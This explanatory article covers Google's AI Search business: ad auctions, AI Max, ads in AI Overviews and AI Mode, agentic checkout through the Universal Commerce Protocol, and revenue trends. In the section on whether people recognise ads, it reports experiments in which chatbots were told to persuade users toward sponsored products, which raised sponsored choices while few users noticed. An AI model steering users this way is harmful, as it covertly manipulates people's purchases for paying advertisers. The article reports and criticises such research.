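Both statements can be true. Safari's count leaves out searches that iPhone owners make in Google's own app or in Chrome, and Google's total includes them. Apple also had a financial interest in the case in which it testified, because Google pays it to be the default search engine in Safari and the court was considering whether to forbid such payments. Evidence that AI was already weakening Google's position helped the case for allowing the payments. The fall in Safari searches came a month before Google opened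 AI Mode to everyone in the United States, so it cannot show whether AI Mode later added searches or replaced them.

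## How ads are matched to long questions and shown in AI answers

Google earns money from a search only if an advertiser will pay to appear in its results. On the July call, Schindler said Gemini was helping Google find relevant ads for longer searches "previously difficult to monetize". The difficulty comes from how Google sells ordinary search ads.

### Keywords and the auction

An advertiser gives Google a list of keywords, the words and phrases that should bring up its ad. It also sets a bid, the most it will pay for a click, and chooses how closely a search has to match a keyword. Exact match covers searches with the same meaning as the keyword, phrase match covers searches that include that meaning, and broad match covers related searches. Negative keywords keep the ad from showing on searches that contain them, so a shop that sells only new shoes might block "second-hand".

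When someone searches, Google runs an auction among the ads that match. The highest bid doesn't always win, because Google earns nothing from an ad that nobody clicks. Google therefore predicts each ad's click-through rate, the share of times people click on it when they see it. In simplified form, it ranks the ads like this:

score = bid × predicted click-through rate

An advertiser then pays just enough per click to stay above the next ad:

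price per click = score of the next ad ÷ own predicted click-through rate

Three invented shops bidding on "running shoes" would come out in this order:

| Shop | Bid | Predicted click-through rate | Score | Price per click |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $2.00 | 6% | 12 cents | $1.50 |
| B | $3.00 | 3% | 9 cents | $2.00 |
| C | $1.50 | 4% | 6 cents | Google's minimum |

Shop B bids the most but comes second, and it pays more per click than Shop A because people are less likely to click on its ad. The real formula also accounts for how relevant the ad is, how good the advertiser's web page is and what else Google knows about the search. An ad whose score is too low does not appear, even if there is room for it.

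This system works well for short, common searches. Advertisers pick keywords that many people type, and few would think of "which running shoes suit flat feet and wet pavements and cost less than $120". Google also deactivates keywords that hardly anyone searches for. It has said for years that about 15% of each day's searches are new to it, so no keyword list could cover them all. Broad match could connect some of these searches with an ad, but Google then had little click history to use in predicting a click-through rate. As a result, long questions often had no ads.

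### The "dual prediction"

According to AllMind's transcript, Schindler said Google's search ads rely on "a dual prediction" of how useful an ad will be to the searcher and how much it will be worth to the advertiser. He did not explain how Google calculates either. The usefulness prediction sounds like a broader version of predicted click-through rate, while the value prediction fits automated bidding, in which Google sets a separate bid for each search on the advertiser's behalf.

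To do this, Google estimates how likely a click is to lead to a conversion, which is whatever the advertiser wants from it, such as a sale or a request for a quote. The advertiser sets a target for return on ad spend, or ROAS, the sales value it wants for each dollar it spends on ads. The bid is then roughly:

bid = chance of a sale × value of the sale ÷ target ROAS

If 4% of clicks on a search lead to a $110 sale, each click brings in $4.40 on average. A shop that wants $4 of sales for every $1 of advertising can bid $1.10. If Google uses Gemini to infer from the wording that this user is nearly ready to buy, and raises its estimate of the chance of a sale to 8%, the bid doubles to $2.20.

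A long question can therefore be more valuable than a short one once Google can interpret it. Someone who types "running shoes" might want to buy a pair, read reviews or look at pictures, while someone who mentions flat feet, wet pavements and a budget gives a retailer much more information about what they want. Google also benefits, since higher bids tend to raise the price of a click.

As evidence that Gemini improves the matching, Schindler cited a "20% improvement in showing highly relevant ads" among shopping ads, which show a retailer's product with its photo and price. He didn't say who judged the relevance or how many ads were highly relevant before. The share could have gone from 50% to 60% or from 5% to 6%. He also gave no figures for clicks or sales, the results advertisers care about.

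### A long question under AI Max

Suppose a shop sells stability shoes, which support flat feet, and its only keyword is the exact-match keyword "stability running shoes". The long question about flat feet and wet pavements doesn't mean the same thing as that keyword, so the shop's ad cannot enter the auction. The shop then turns on AI Max.

Ginny Marvin, who handles advertisers' questions for Google, explained in Search Engine Land's *Ginny Marvin clarifies AI Max, AI Search ads* that AI Max treats exact and phrase keywords like broad match. AI Max also adds keywordless matching, in which Google reads the shop's ads and web pages to find suitable searches. Google might connect flat feet with the shop's keyword and find a $110 stability shoe with good wet grip on its site, which would allow the ad to compete.

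Google can also change the ad. It might write a new headline from the text of the shop's site, such as "Stability shoes under $120", and send anyone who clicks to the page for that shoe instead of the page the shop chose. The auction then works as before.

To limit this, the shop can switch off the expanded matching for a group of ads, block particular brands, exclude pages of its site, choose which places the searches should be about, and ban words from the text Google writes. In May, Marvin described an upcoming tool called AI Brief, which would accept instructions such as "never mention prices". Google warns that turning AI Max off also disables the brand exclusions in that campaign, and that the expanded matching doesn't work if the advertiser sets bids by hand.

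Google can make mistakes at each step, such as showing the ad to someone who wants insoles or writing a headline with a price the shop has since raised. The shop pays for the click anyway. Consultant Claire Jarrett's *Guide to AI Max in Google Ads* warns advertisers that "you'll also pay for Google's guesses" unless they use negative keywords aggressively. Negative keywords work for a recurring mistake, such as "insoles". They work less well when every bad match has different wording, because the shop learns about each one from its search terms report only after paying for it. Automated bidding reduces this waste by lowering bids on the kinds of searches that don't produce sales, provided the shop gives Google accurate sales data.

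Schindler called AI Max the "core building block" for advertisers who want to take full part in Google's AI products. But Marvin said ordinary broad-match keywords also qualify an ad for AI Overviews and AI Mode, so an advertiser can appear there without letting Google rewrite its ads.

### What the performance figures leave out

Schindler said that half a million advertisers had adopted AI Max. He didn't say how many advertisers Google has, how much of their spending goes through AI Max, or whether a company that tried it in one small campaign counts. The number will become harder to interpret because Google plans to automatically move campaigns that use Dynamic Search Ads, an older keywordless format, into AI Max. Google first scheduled the move for September 2026, but Search Engine Roundtable found that it had changed the date in its documentation to February 2027.

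Schindler's main claim about results was that advertisers who adopt AI Max or Performance Max, a type of campaign that runs across all of Google's properties, get 15% more conversions or conversion value on Search at a similar ROAS. AdExchanger's *Alphabet Smashes Ad Revenue Earnings Again* gives the figure as 50%, but AllMind and PPC Land both give 15%, which is close to the 14% Google claimed when it launched AI Max in 2025. AdExchanger's reporter probably misheard "fifteen" as "fifty". The article also describes a gain in "overall conversions or ROAS", although Schindler said ROAS stayed about the same.

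Google gave more detail about the 14% than the 15%, saying it came from internal 2025 data that excluded retail, the industry Schindler named first when he explained the growth in Search revenue. In its launch announcement, Google gave a typical gain of 27% for campaigns that still mostly used exact and phrase keywords. These campaigns probably gained more because they had been missing the most searches. An advertiser that already uses broad match would probably gain less than average.

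Schindler gave no sample, period or method for the 15% figure. If Google compared advertisers who adopted the tools with those who didn't, some of the difference may come from the kind of company that adopts new tools. ROAS could also have declined and still be described as "similar".

PPC Land reports that independent tests published in November 2025 found a higher cost per conversion for AI Max than for exact, phrase and broad match in the same campaigns. This finding and Google's can both be true. Suppose a campaign makes 100 sales at an advertising cost of $20 each, and AI Max adds 15 more at $27 each. The average cost across all 115 sales is $20.91, so Google can fairly describe the result as 15% more sales at a similar return. A tester who compares AI Max's sales with the others will find that they cost 35% more each.

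The second calculation is more useful to the advertiser. An advertiser that earns $25 on each sale before ad costs makes $5 on each original sale and loses $2 on each extra one. The tests also have a weakness, because AI Max and the ordinary keywords were competing for different searches, and AI Max may have got the harder ones. A fairer test would turn on AI Max for a random half of a campaign's traffic and compare total sales and spending between the halves.

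The one example Schindler named was AAA Auto Club Enterprises, a group of American motoring clubs that also sells insurance. With AI Max, it got 17% more conversions and paid 11% less for each lead (potential customer). If the conversions were leads, its spending rose by about 4% (1.17 × 0.89 = 1.04), a better result than the average Schindler claimed. But Google picked the example, and Schindler did not say how long the comparison lasted or how many of the extra leads bought insurance.

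The "billions of net new searches" that Schindler credited to AI Max are also hard to assess. He told Josey that they "weren't really monetizable before", but did not say what period the figure covered or how much revenue the searches produced. If there were five billion a year, they would make up at most 0.1% of all Google searches. Outsiders can't check the number because Google does not publish how many searches carry ads.

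Even if AI Max works as Google describes, it won't help every advertiser. In a comment under Mobile Dev Memo's *Alphabet Q2 2026 earnings* (2026), the newsletter's author wrote that better targeting would crowd some advertisers out of auctions. If Shop A were the only one to match a long question, it would pay Google's minimum price, but if AI Max brought in Shop B, Shop A would have to pay $1.50. Early adopters may therefore have had cheap clicks on long questions that become more expensive as others join, and Google earns more in both stages.

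### Ads around and inside AI Overviews

Google can show ads above, below or inside an AI Overview. Google says in *About ads and AI Overviews*, a help page for advertisers, that ads can appear above and below Overviews in all of the more than 200 markets that have them. Ads inside Overviews are available in English in 12 countries, including the United States, India and Nigeria. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent study, found ads above some of the Overviews it examined.

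An ad inside an AI Overview has to fit the Overview as well as the search. Google gives the example of someone who asks why their pool is green and how to clean it. The question mentions no product, but if the Overview suggests vacuuming the pool, Google can show ads for pool vacuums. The wording of the answer affects which advertisers can appear, so a suggestion that Gemini includes or leaves out may have commercial value. Google doesn't say that it takes this value into account when it writes the answer.

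Advertisers can't limit their ads to Overviews or opt out of appearing there. Google keeps ads out of Overviews on sensitive subjects, including healthcare, gambling and finance. Finance was one of the two industries that contributed most to Search revenue growth in the second quarter, so under this rule its contribution came from ads shown elsewhere.

Schindler was encouraged by monetization on searches with Overviews even though Google had extended them to more commercial queries. But that extension would itself raise the average revenue per search with an Overview, because commercial searches earn more. The average could rise even if Google lost revenue on the added searches, since a good summary might satisfy someone who would otherwise have clicked on an ad. Suppose 100 searches have Overviews, of which 90 are informational and earn 1 cent each and 10 are commercial and earn 8 cents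 each. The average is 1.7 cents. Google then adds Overviews to 50 more commercial searches, which used to earn 10 cents each and now earn 8. The average rises to 3.8 cents, although Google has lost 2 cents on every search it added.

Schindler did not say what he was comparing. A holdout experiment would show how much the same searches earn with and without an Overview.

The ad-monitoring company Adthena found in 2025 that click-through rates on search ads were 8 to 12 percentage points lower when an Overview appeared, according to PPC Land. Some of that gap may exist because Overviews tend to appear on complicated questions, where people may click on fewer ads anyway. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, said in October 2025 that revenue with Overviews had been "relatively stable" because an increase in searches made up for fewer clicks on some queries.

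### The ad formats in AI Mode

Ads started appearing in AI Mode in late 2025. By mid-2026 they were common on commercial searches in the United States, according to a study by SE Ranking, a search software company, reported in Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries*. SE Ranking entered 50,032 commercial keywords on 30 June and got a text ad on 29.45% of them, more often where clicks were expensive. According to TechWyse's *Google AI Mode Serves Text Ads on 29% of Commercial Queries*, SE Ranking chose keywords likely to bring up text ads, so the figure doesn't apply to all AI Mode searches. The figure also excludes the rows of product ads. Keywords are usually much shorter than the questions people ask in AI Mode, so the study provides little evidence of how well Google matches ads to long questions.

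Schindler named three ad formats on the call. The simplest adds sitelinks, which are links to particular pages of the advertiser's site, below an ordinary text ad. In AI Mode, Google now chooses these links to suit the conversation. For example, a shoe shop's ad might include a link to its wide-fit page after a question about wide sizes.

Direct Offers are deals that appear in the AI Mode response while someone is comparing products. Google began a pilot in January 2026 with brands including Chewy, Gap and L'Oreal, and Schindler said IHG Hotels & Resorts would soon show offers to people planning trips. Google said in *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) that advertisers would be able to upload discounts, giveaways and coupons, set limits, and let Gemini put together a deal for a particular search. Two people who ask about the same product could see different offers. Google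 also planned to let shoppers complete some of these purchases without leaving Search.

Highlighted Answers are sponsored entries in a list of recommendations. If someone asks AI Mode for the best language apps for a trip, a paid app can appear alongside the ones Gemini recommends. Google says that only highly relevant, high-quality ads qualify. It labels them "Sponsored" and includes what it calls an "independent AI explainer", in which Gemini describes the product next to the advertiser's own material. "Independent" is an overstatement, since the explainer is part of an ad and Google gets paid when someone clicks on the ad. Google has not said whether the explainer can mention a product's faults.

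When the format went live, the market researcher Juozas Kaziukenas posted a screenshot in which the paid entry looked much like the unpaid ones. MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* quotes the analyst Debra Aho Williamson, who noticed that AI seemed to have written the text under the ad and called the "blending of organic and sponsored" troubling.

Advertisers can see their total clicks and sales but can't tell how many came from ads in AI answers. Marvin said in May that Google doesn't report ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode separately from other ads at the top of the page.

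### More ads in longer conversations

Google expanded advertising in AI Mode on 28 October, the day it told investors that AI Mode earned less than ordinary Search. The company added ten countries, including India, Canada and Australia, and said Brazil, Mexico and the United Kingdom would follow by the end of the year, according to *Google Expands Ads In AI Mode In More Countries* (2026) by Barry Schwartz, who runs Search Engine Roundtable. In the United States, Google also introduced ads under the answers to follow-up questions.

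Schwartz tried this on 6 November, and Rijo (2026) described the result in *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*. Schwartz first asked which foldable phone to get. AI Mode recommended five phones, compared them and asked whether Schwartz used an iPhone or an Android phone. Four sponsored products appeared below the answer, three of them versions of Samsung's Galaxy Z Fold 8. Schwartz replied "i love iphones, does the duo need a case?" AI Mode advised buying one and named two cases made by Apple. Four more ads followed, including one for a $45.99 case from Vyrloom, a brand AI Mode hadn't mentioned in its answer.

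The search "does the duo need a case?" would be difficult to match with an ad on its own. Google could match it because it was clear from earlier in the conversation that the Duo was a foldable iPhone. Schwartz had also said which phones they liked, in answer to a question from AI Mode. A conversation therefore gives Google more information to match ads with and more places to show them. Schwartz saw further ads on the third and fourth follow-ups.

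That was one test, and Google hasn't said how often such ads appear. In *Google AI Mode With Four Ads* (2026), Schwartz also reported up to four text ads in a single response, but wasn't sure this was new. US advertisers can't opt out of AI Mode while staying in ordinary Search, and Google doesn't tell them which turn of a conversation produced a click.

### Whether people recognize the ads

Google says that clear labels distinguish ads from ordinary recommendations. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reported that Google repeated this promise when it expanded AI Mode ads in October. Google also says that people find the ads in AI Overviews helpful, citing internal data from 2024.

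*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) tested ads in AI Overviews with 303 people, varying where the ad appeared and whether it had a label. People were less likely to recognize an ad when it appeared inside the Overview, even if it was labeled. Lower recognition predicted a stronger intention to buy. Only about 38 people saw each of the eight versions, and the experiment measured what people said they would do.

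In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave 179 people a chatbot with no ads, unlabeled ads or labeled ads. Participants had trouble spotting the ads and rated answers with unlabeled ads more highly. Once they learned about the ads, they found them manipulative and intrusive. A company that hides its ads well may therefore get better ratings until people find out.

In the largest experiment, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to pick an e-book to receive. They had secretly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book by chance. Afterwards they asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and which books it favored. The last column shows the average share of those guesses that were right, counting people who noticed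 nothing as zero.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Identified the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

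Moving from a search engine to a chatbot made no significant difference when the chatbot described the books neutrally, but persuasion had a large effect. The labels and warning reduced that effect by only 5.7 points, which could be due to chance. People didn't seem to regret their choices much. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered a dollar instead, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 points in the three persuasion groups.

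AI Mode's rows of product ads are most like the second version, in which the effect came from position and was small. Highlighted Answers are closer to the persuasion versions, because Gemini writes about the paid product. So are the AI-powered shopping ads Google announced in May for ordinary Search, which include text explaining why a product "may be the right choice" for the user. But Salvi and colleagues told their chatbots to push the sponsored books, and Google has not said that it tells Gemini to do anything similar. How strongly these ads influence people depends largely on what Google tells the model to write.

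The position of an ad also affects how people feel about it. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), Ai, Liu and colleagues took 258 chatbot conversations and placed the same ad before the answer, early in it, late in it or after it. They collected 18,576 judgments from people comparing two versions at a time. Readers liked labeled ads best after the answer and said they would be most likely to click on them there. They preferred unlabeled ads late in the answer, where the text led into them. This suggests that a labeled row of products at the end of a response suits both users and advertisers better than a labeled entry in the middle, where Highlighted Answers appear. However, the researchers tested short passages of text instead of list entries, and participants did not actually click on any ads.

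Google has kept testing ad designs that look more like the answers around them. In September, *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* (Schwartz, 2026) described ads that looked like normal AI Mode text with normal links, under the word "Sponsored". In October, Google tested a list of products under a line that could read "Sponsored" or "All products". Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products*, studied screenshots but could not tell whether the items under "All products" were ads.

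## Agents and checkout inside Search

Google would like people to be able to buy a product they have chosen without leaving Search. Pichai, who had listed agents among Search's new capabilities, said more about them on the July call when the analyst Brian Nowak asked about returns on AI investment. He said that in Google's "core information businesses", investors could think about "end-to-end agentic experiences" that do much more for people. For someone planning a barbecue, that might mean software that goes beyond finding recipes and shops, as an ordinary search does, and also writes the shopping list, compares grocers, fills a basket and pays.

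Pichai mostly talked about future products. According to AllMind's transcript, he said there is "still a lot of work ahead" before consumers get them. He did not estimate what the products might earn.

Schindler said Google and the retail industry had established the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) as "the new standard for agentic commerce", and that merchants were rapidly adopting it. He also mentioned Universal Cart, a single shopping basket for items from several retailers, which Google had announced in May but not yet released.

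### How an order passes through UCP

The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which Google introduced in January 2026, defines a set of requests that any agent can send to any participating shop. Without a common standard, an agent needs a custom connection to each shop or has to click through the website as a person would, because every shop has its own catalog, basket and payment page.

Suppose the person planning the barbecue asks for buns, sausages and a jar of peanut sauce from an invented grocer. Under the specifications published by the Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), the order would go roughly like this:

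1. The grocer publishes a profile, a file at a standard location on its website. It lists the functions the grocer supports, such as checkout, delivery and discounts, along with the payment methods it takes and where to send requests. It also contains public keys, which let others verify that a message really came from the grocer.
2. The agent sends a request with a link to its own profile. The grocer's server compares the two profiles and uses only the functions they share. If the agent can't handle discounts, the order goes ahead without them.
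3. The agent opens a checkout with the three items. The server replies with prices and a list of problems, such as a missing email address or sausages that are out of stock. The agent fixes what it can and tries again.
4. The shopper reviews the order on an ordinary checkout screen and confirms it.
5. The agent's operator passes the payment details to the grocer, usually as a token, a code that stands in for the card number. The grocer takes the payment and must send a confirmation email.

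The rules for the third step suit groceries fairly well. The Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* lets a shop attach an allergen warning that the agent's operator must show next to the item and can't let the shopper dismiss. An agent can also tell a grocer that the shopper belongs to the grocer's loyalty program. The grocer may show the member's price right away but must verify the membership before completing the sale.

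If a grocer's system can't accept a delivery slot from an agent, it returns a link and the shopper finishes the order on the grocer's website, ideally with the items still in the basket. Many grocery orders could end this way, because customers usually have to choose a slot.

The fourth step limits what the AI can do. An agent may fill the basket, but a person normally has to place the order, on a screen that works the same way every time. The exception is an extension based on the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). Google's *Introducing the Universal Cart and more ways to help you shop* (2026) explained that a user would tell the agent which brands and products to buy and how much it could spend. The agent would buy only when those conditions were met, and a tamper-proof digital record would show what the user had authorized. Google planned to introduce AP2 first in Gemini Spark, its personal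 agent, rather than in Search.

The grocer remains the merchant of record, meaning the legal seller. It takes payment, fulfills the order and handles refunds. It also receives the delivery details it needs (name, address and email), which the shopper may already have saved in Google Wallet.

The protocol's website goes further and promises businesses "full ownership of customer relationships". That is too strong when the sale happens inside Google, because Google has the conversation that led to the order, including which other grocers the shopper considered and which items the shopper removed from the basket. None of the five steps gives the grocer that information. Search Engine Journal noted that Google's original announcement didn't explain how it would share data with retailers or what reports they would get.

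### Universal Cart

Universal Cart keeps products from different shops in one basket. The barbecue planner could add food from the grocer while using AI Mode, add charcoal from a hardware shop in the Gemini app, and find both in the cart a few days later. Meanwhile, Google looks for price drops and promo codes, and can suggest which saved card gives the best rewards. *Google Search product panels gain Add to cart and Buy now buttons* (Rijo, 2026) describes a code that cut the price of a $70 case to $59.50 inside Google's product panel.

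Schindler told investors that shoppers would be able to add items from different retailers and "buy in a single checkout". The product Google released is more complicated. *Google's Universal Cart reaches US Search and Gemini, but not YouTube* (Rijo, 2026) explains that shoppers can pay many stores with Google Pay inside the cart, or transfer their items to a merchant's own site and pay there. Each UCP checkout also involves a single seller, so the food and the charcoal would be two orders, with two confirmation emails and probably two deliveries, even if the shopper sees one basket.

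Google had promised the cart in US Search and the Gemini app for the summer, but the rollout began on 15 October. The launch announcement didn't mention YouTube or Gmail, where Google had also said the cart would appear. It also didn't mention a feature that would warn shoppers about incompatible products, such as computer parts that don't fit together.

### How many shops take part

In July, Schindler named Target and Steve Madden as merchants that were live on UCP. Haynes, writing after the call in Search Engine Journal's *The Future Of Search & AI*, had seen UCP only on Wayfair and a few Walmart products in search results, and had clients on Google's waiting list. Merchants may have been "rapidly adopting" UCP in the sense of signing up, but shoppers were not yet likely to notice it.

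*An intelligent new shopping cart* (Ganapathy, 2026), the launch post for the cart, has the latest list of retailers. It names Nike, Sephora, Target, Ulta Beauty, Walmart and Wayfair, "and many Shopify merchants", but gives no total. Google had named the same six large retailers in May, so the list of big brands had not visibly grown in five months. The number of smaller shops may have grown a lot, since Shopify provides the software behind millions of online stores.

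Even a full count of merchants would overstate how much people can buy this way. Google's *About Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) integration in Merchant Center* describes the checkout as an early access program for select merchants, and only products that a merchant has specially marked in its data get a "Buy" button. Google hasn't said how many of the more than 60 billion listings in its catalog carry the button.

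Google is extending the checkout to other countries. *Google Brings UCP Direct Checkout To AI Mode In Canada* (Osmundson, 2026) reported in November that Canadian shoppers were getting it in AI Mode and the Gemini app. Google had also planned to bring it to Australia and later the United Kingdom.

### Restaurant reservations

Near the end of his prepared remarks, Schindler mentioned "agentic dining reservations on OpenTable", a restaurant booking service. He was describing the work of a Google cloud customer, not a new feature of Google Search. Booking Holdings, which owns OpenTable, had expanded its cloud contract and was using Google's AI to build new services of its own. Such an agent might take a request like "a table for six on Friday, somewhere with a garden", find restaurants with space and make the booking. Schindler didn't describe the steps or give a launch date.

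Google connects to OpenTable in its Gemini app. *Now you can connect even more of your favorite apps* (Lowe, 2026) listed the British version of OpenTable among the services people would soon be able to use there to reserve dinner. Google's closest plan for Search itself was hotel booking. In May, the company said people would be able to book a hotel in AI Mode within months, and order food delivery from a conversation in Google Maps.

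### Apps connected to AI Mode

Six days before the call, Google announced that US users could link the grocery delivery company Instacart, the design tool Canva, and YouTube Music to AI Mode (Mistry and Araújo, 2026, *Connect more of your apps to Search*). In the announcement's example of a barbecue, AI Mode helps with the grocery list and puts the ingredients in the user's Instacart cart. The user then checks out on Instacart's app or website.

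Haynes described the same feature as an agent that would add the ingredients to the cart "and order them for you from Instacart". According to Google's announcement, however, the user still places the order and pays on Instacart. The connection therefore does less than UCP, which can take the shopper through payment on Google's screen.

Connected apps also differ from Personal Intelligence, which brings a user's own information into AI Mode. A connected app acts on requests from AI Mode.

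Search Engine Journal's *Google’s AI Mode Now Connects To Your Apps* reported that the earlier connections in the Gemini app use Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside tools. A company that builds an MCP connection can also offer it to other AI assistants. But Google chooses which companies appear in AI Mode, and it didn't explain in its announcement how a company can be included.

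### A connected app or a website any agent can use

Haynes had been advising businesses to build tools for agents with WebMCP. After Google's announcement, Haynes wondered whether apps inside AI Mode would take over that role. WebMCP is a proposed web standard, developed by engineers at Google and Microsoft, that lets a web page list the actions an agent can take on it. A grocer's page might offer an "add to basket" tool that takes a product and a quantity. An agent working in the browser could call that tool directly instead of finding the right button on the page.

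The barbecue order would differ in several ways under each system:

| | Connected app | UCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the grocer builds | Nothing new, if it already sells through Instacart | A profile and a checkout connection | Tools on its own web pages |
| Which agents can use it | Google's AI Mode, in this case | Any agent that supports UCP | Any browser agent that supports WebMCP |
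| Where the shopper pays | Instacart | Google's screen or the grocer's site | The grocer's site |
| Who controls access | Google and Instacart | Google, for checkout on Google | The grocer |

A connected app can reach AI Mode's users without making them visit another site first. The drawback for the grocer is that the customer deals with Instacart. A grocer that doesn't sell through Instacart isn't part of the process, however well its website ranks.

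With WebMCP, the grocer doesn't need anyone's permission and keeps the customer on its own site. But the tools are useless until agents visit the page, and an agent still has to choose this grocer over others. For a small business, that could be as hard as ranking well in search results.

Anyone can read the UCP specification and build a shop or an agent that follows it, but in practice a shop does so to reach a particular company's users. Salesforce's *Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) Integration*, a guide for merchants, describes Google as the first live platform. Until other platforms go live, a merchant that Google hasn't accepted gets little from supporting the standard.

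Google also has a feature called agentic checkout, which buys a product on the merchant's ordinary website when the customer tells it to. A business may end up supporting several of these methods at once.

### What Google could earn from a purchase

Because advertisers pay for clicks rather than sales, a comparison between an ad and a commission has to include the clicks that lead to nothing:

ad revenue per sale = price per click ÷ share of clicks that lead to a sale

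If the grocer pays 32 cents a click and 4% of clicks lead to an order, Google earns $8 in ad revenue per order ($0.32 ÷ 0.04). With an average order of $80, it would need a 10% commission to earn the same amount. In general, the commission that matches ad revenue is 1 divided by the advertiser's return on ad spend (sales per dollar of advertising). The grocer's return is 10. For a shop with a return of 4, the matching commission would be 25%.

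Few grocers could afford a 10% commission on top of their ads, but Google might profit from checkout without one. Google suggests on its help page for merchants that a shorter checkout may reduce abandoned baskets. If the share of clicks that lead to an order rose from 4% to 5%, the grocer could pay 40 cents a click and still get the same return, and Google would earn 25% more per click. This depends on the purchase starting with an ad, and in May Google said it would add UCP checkout to Direct Offers and to shopping ads on YouTube.

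Google would find it harder to make money from a purchase that involves no ad. AI Mode might recommend the grocer in an unpaid answer, or an agent might reorder the same food every Friday under a standing instruction. A commission would be the obvious way to earn something from either sale.

Google has not announced a merchant fee for the cart. Rijo pointed out that the launch post did not include what merchants pay, so the service could be free or have private terms. Google charged commissions on an earlier checkout service, Buy on Google, then dropped them in 2020 and closed the service in 2023. In *Google's Next Big Bet Is a Business It's Never Won*, Webster (2026) argued after the October results that Google was relying on commerce to make up for lower earnings from AI searches, despite never having succeeded in commerce.

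On the October call, Pichai said agentic features were coming to Search next and that Google's approach was to build the experience first, "followed by monetization" (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Merchants that join now therefore can't be sure what the service will cost them later.

### Merchants' objections and Google's replies

Search Engine Journal illustrated one objection to checkout on Google with a shop that spends $30 on ads to win a customer who buys a $50 product. If the shop makes $20 on the product before advertising, it loses $10 on the sale. It can accept the loss if the customer adds something else to the basket or comes back later. But when checkout happens on Google, the shop has fewer chances to suggest other products and may not be able to use retargeting, which shows ads to people who visited its site but didn't buy.

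The same applies to the barbecue order. On its own site, the grocer could suggest charcoal at checkout, or its own brand of sausages if the shopper's choice is out of stock. Inside AI Mode, Google's agent may make those suggestions instead, and Google has no reason to make it favor the grocer's most profitable product.

Shops normally know when someone fills a cart and leaves without buying, and many send a reminder or a discount. Rijo reported that shops can't see the carts people save in Google's Universal Cart. Google can alert the shopper when the price drops, but the shop doesn't know that anyone was interested.

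Google's standard reply is that the retailer remains the merchant of record. *Under the Hood*, Google's post for developers, adds that merchants own their "business logic", can keep a customized checkout through an embedded option, and send order confirmations and provide support directly to customers. These points address the fear that Google will become the seller, as a marketplace might, but not the complaint about saved carts, because a merchant of record has no role until there is an order.

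The option to transfer a cart to the shop's own site is a better answer. *Google UCP Update Lets Merchants Enable Cart Transfer To Site* (Southern, 2026) reported in September that merchants were getting a way to enable it. A grocer that uses it can show its own offers, sign customers up for its loyalty program and let them pick a delivery slot. But it gives up the faster checkout, and some shoppers may choose a competitor they can pay in a few taps.

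## What Search revenue shows about the AI strategy

Google has announced no fee on purchases through its agents, so for now AI Search has to make money from ads. Alphabet doesn't report ad revenue from AI Overviews or AI Mode separately, but it reports total "Search and other" revenue every quarter. Growth in that total sped up throughout 2025, the year Google opened AI Mode, and slowed after the first quarter of 2026. Amounts marked "about" are calculated from the growth rates.

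| Quarter | Search and other revenue | Growth from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | about $51 billion | 10% |
| Q2 2025 | $54.19 billion | 12% |
| Q3 2025 | about $57 billion | 15% |
| Q4 2025 | about $63 billion | 17% |
| Q1 2026 | $60.4 billion | 19% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.27 billion | 17% |
| Q3 2026 | $63.35 billion | 12% |

On the Q4 earnings call in February 2026, Pichai told investors that Search "continued to accelerate". In the results reported in July, Search revenue growth slowed to 17% after four quarters of acceleration, as Search Engine Journal pointed out. That rate still matched the best quarter of 2025. In a heading on the July results, PPC Land wrongly wrote that Search advertising "accelerates".

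Schindler told the analyst Ron Josey that the 17% was the combined work of many parts of the company, helped by "very, very deep Gemini integration". Retail contributed the most, ahead of finance, technology, and media and entertainment. But Schindler gave no growth rates by industry, and an industry can contribute the most just by being the largest, even if it grows no faster than the others. The Gemini explanation is also hard to test, because Google was building Gemini further into its ad systems all year while revenue growth went from 19% to 17% to 12%. Gemini may have kept growth higher than it would otherwise have been, but something else must explain the quarter-to-quarter changes.

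### Network revenue

Google Network revenue, which comes from ads on other companies' websites and apps, fell 1% in the second quarter, from $7.354 billion to $7.303 billion. Schindler discussed it in one sentence. The decline was smaller than the first quarter's 4%, but PPC Land warned that World Cup demand might have helped.

The drop in Network revenue was tiny compared with the $9.1 billion increase in Search and other revenue over the same year. Alphabet itself lost even less than that drop, because Google passes most Network revenue on to the sites and apps that show the ads.

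The third-quarter filing has more detail. According to Rijo, Network impressions (the number of times Google showed an ad) fell 14% while the price per impression rose 14%. Those changes don't cancel out:

0.86 × 1.14 = 0.98

The figures imply that Network revenue fell by about 2%. According to the filing, AdMob, which serves ads in apps, grew, while AdSense, which serves them mostly on websites, shrank. Websites losing visitors to AI answers could explain this pattern, but sites can also lose visitors to social media and video, or switch to another ad service. We can't tell these causes apart from the Network revenue figure.

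### Was it only a harder comparison?

On the July call, Ashkenazi warned that Alphabet would "begin lapping an acceleration in Search performance" in the third quarter, according to AllMind's transcript. This means that Search revenue would be compared with the stronger quarters of late 2025. The same revenue produces a lower growth rate when the previous year's revenue was higher.

One way to allow for this is to combine two years of growth:

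| Quarter of 2026 | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 19% | 1.10 × 1.19 = 1.31, or 31% |
| Second | 12% | 17% | 1.12 × 1.17 = 1.31, or 31% |
| Third | 15% | 12% | 1.15 × 1.12 = 1.29, or 29% |

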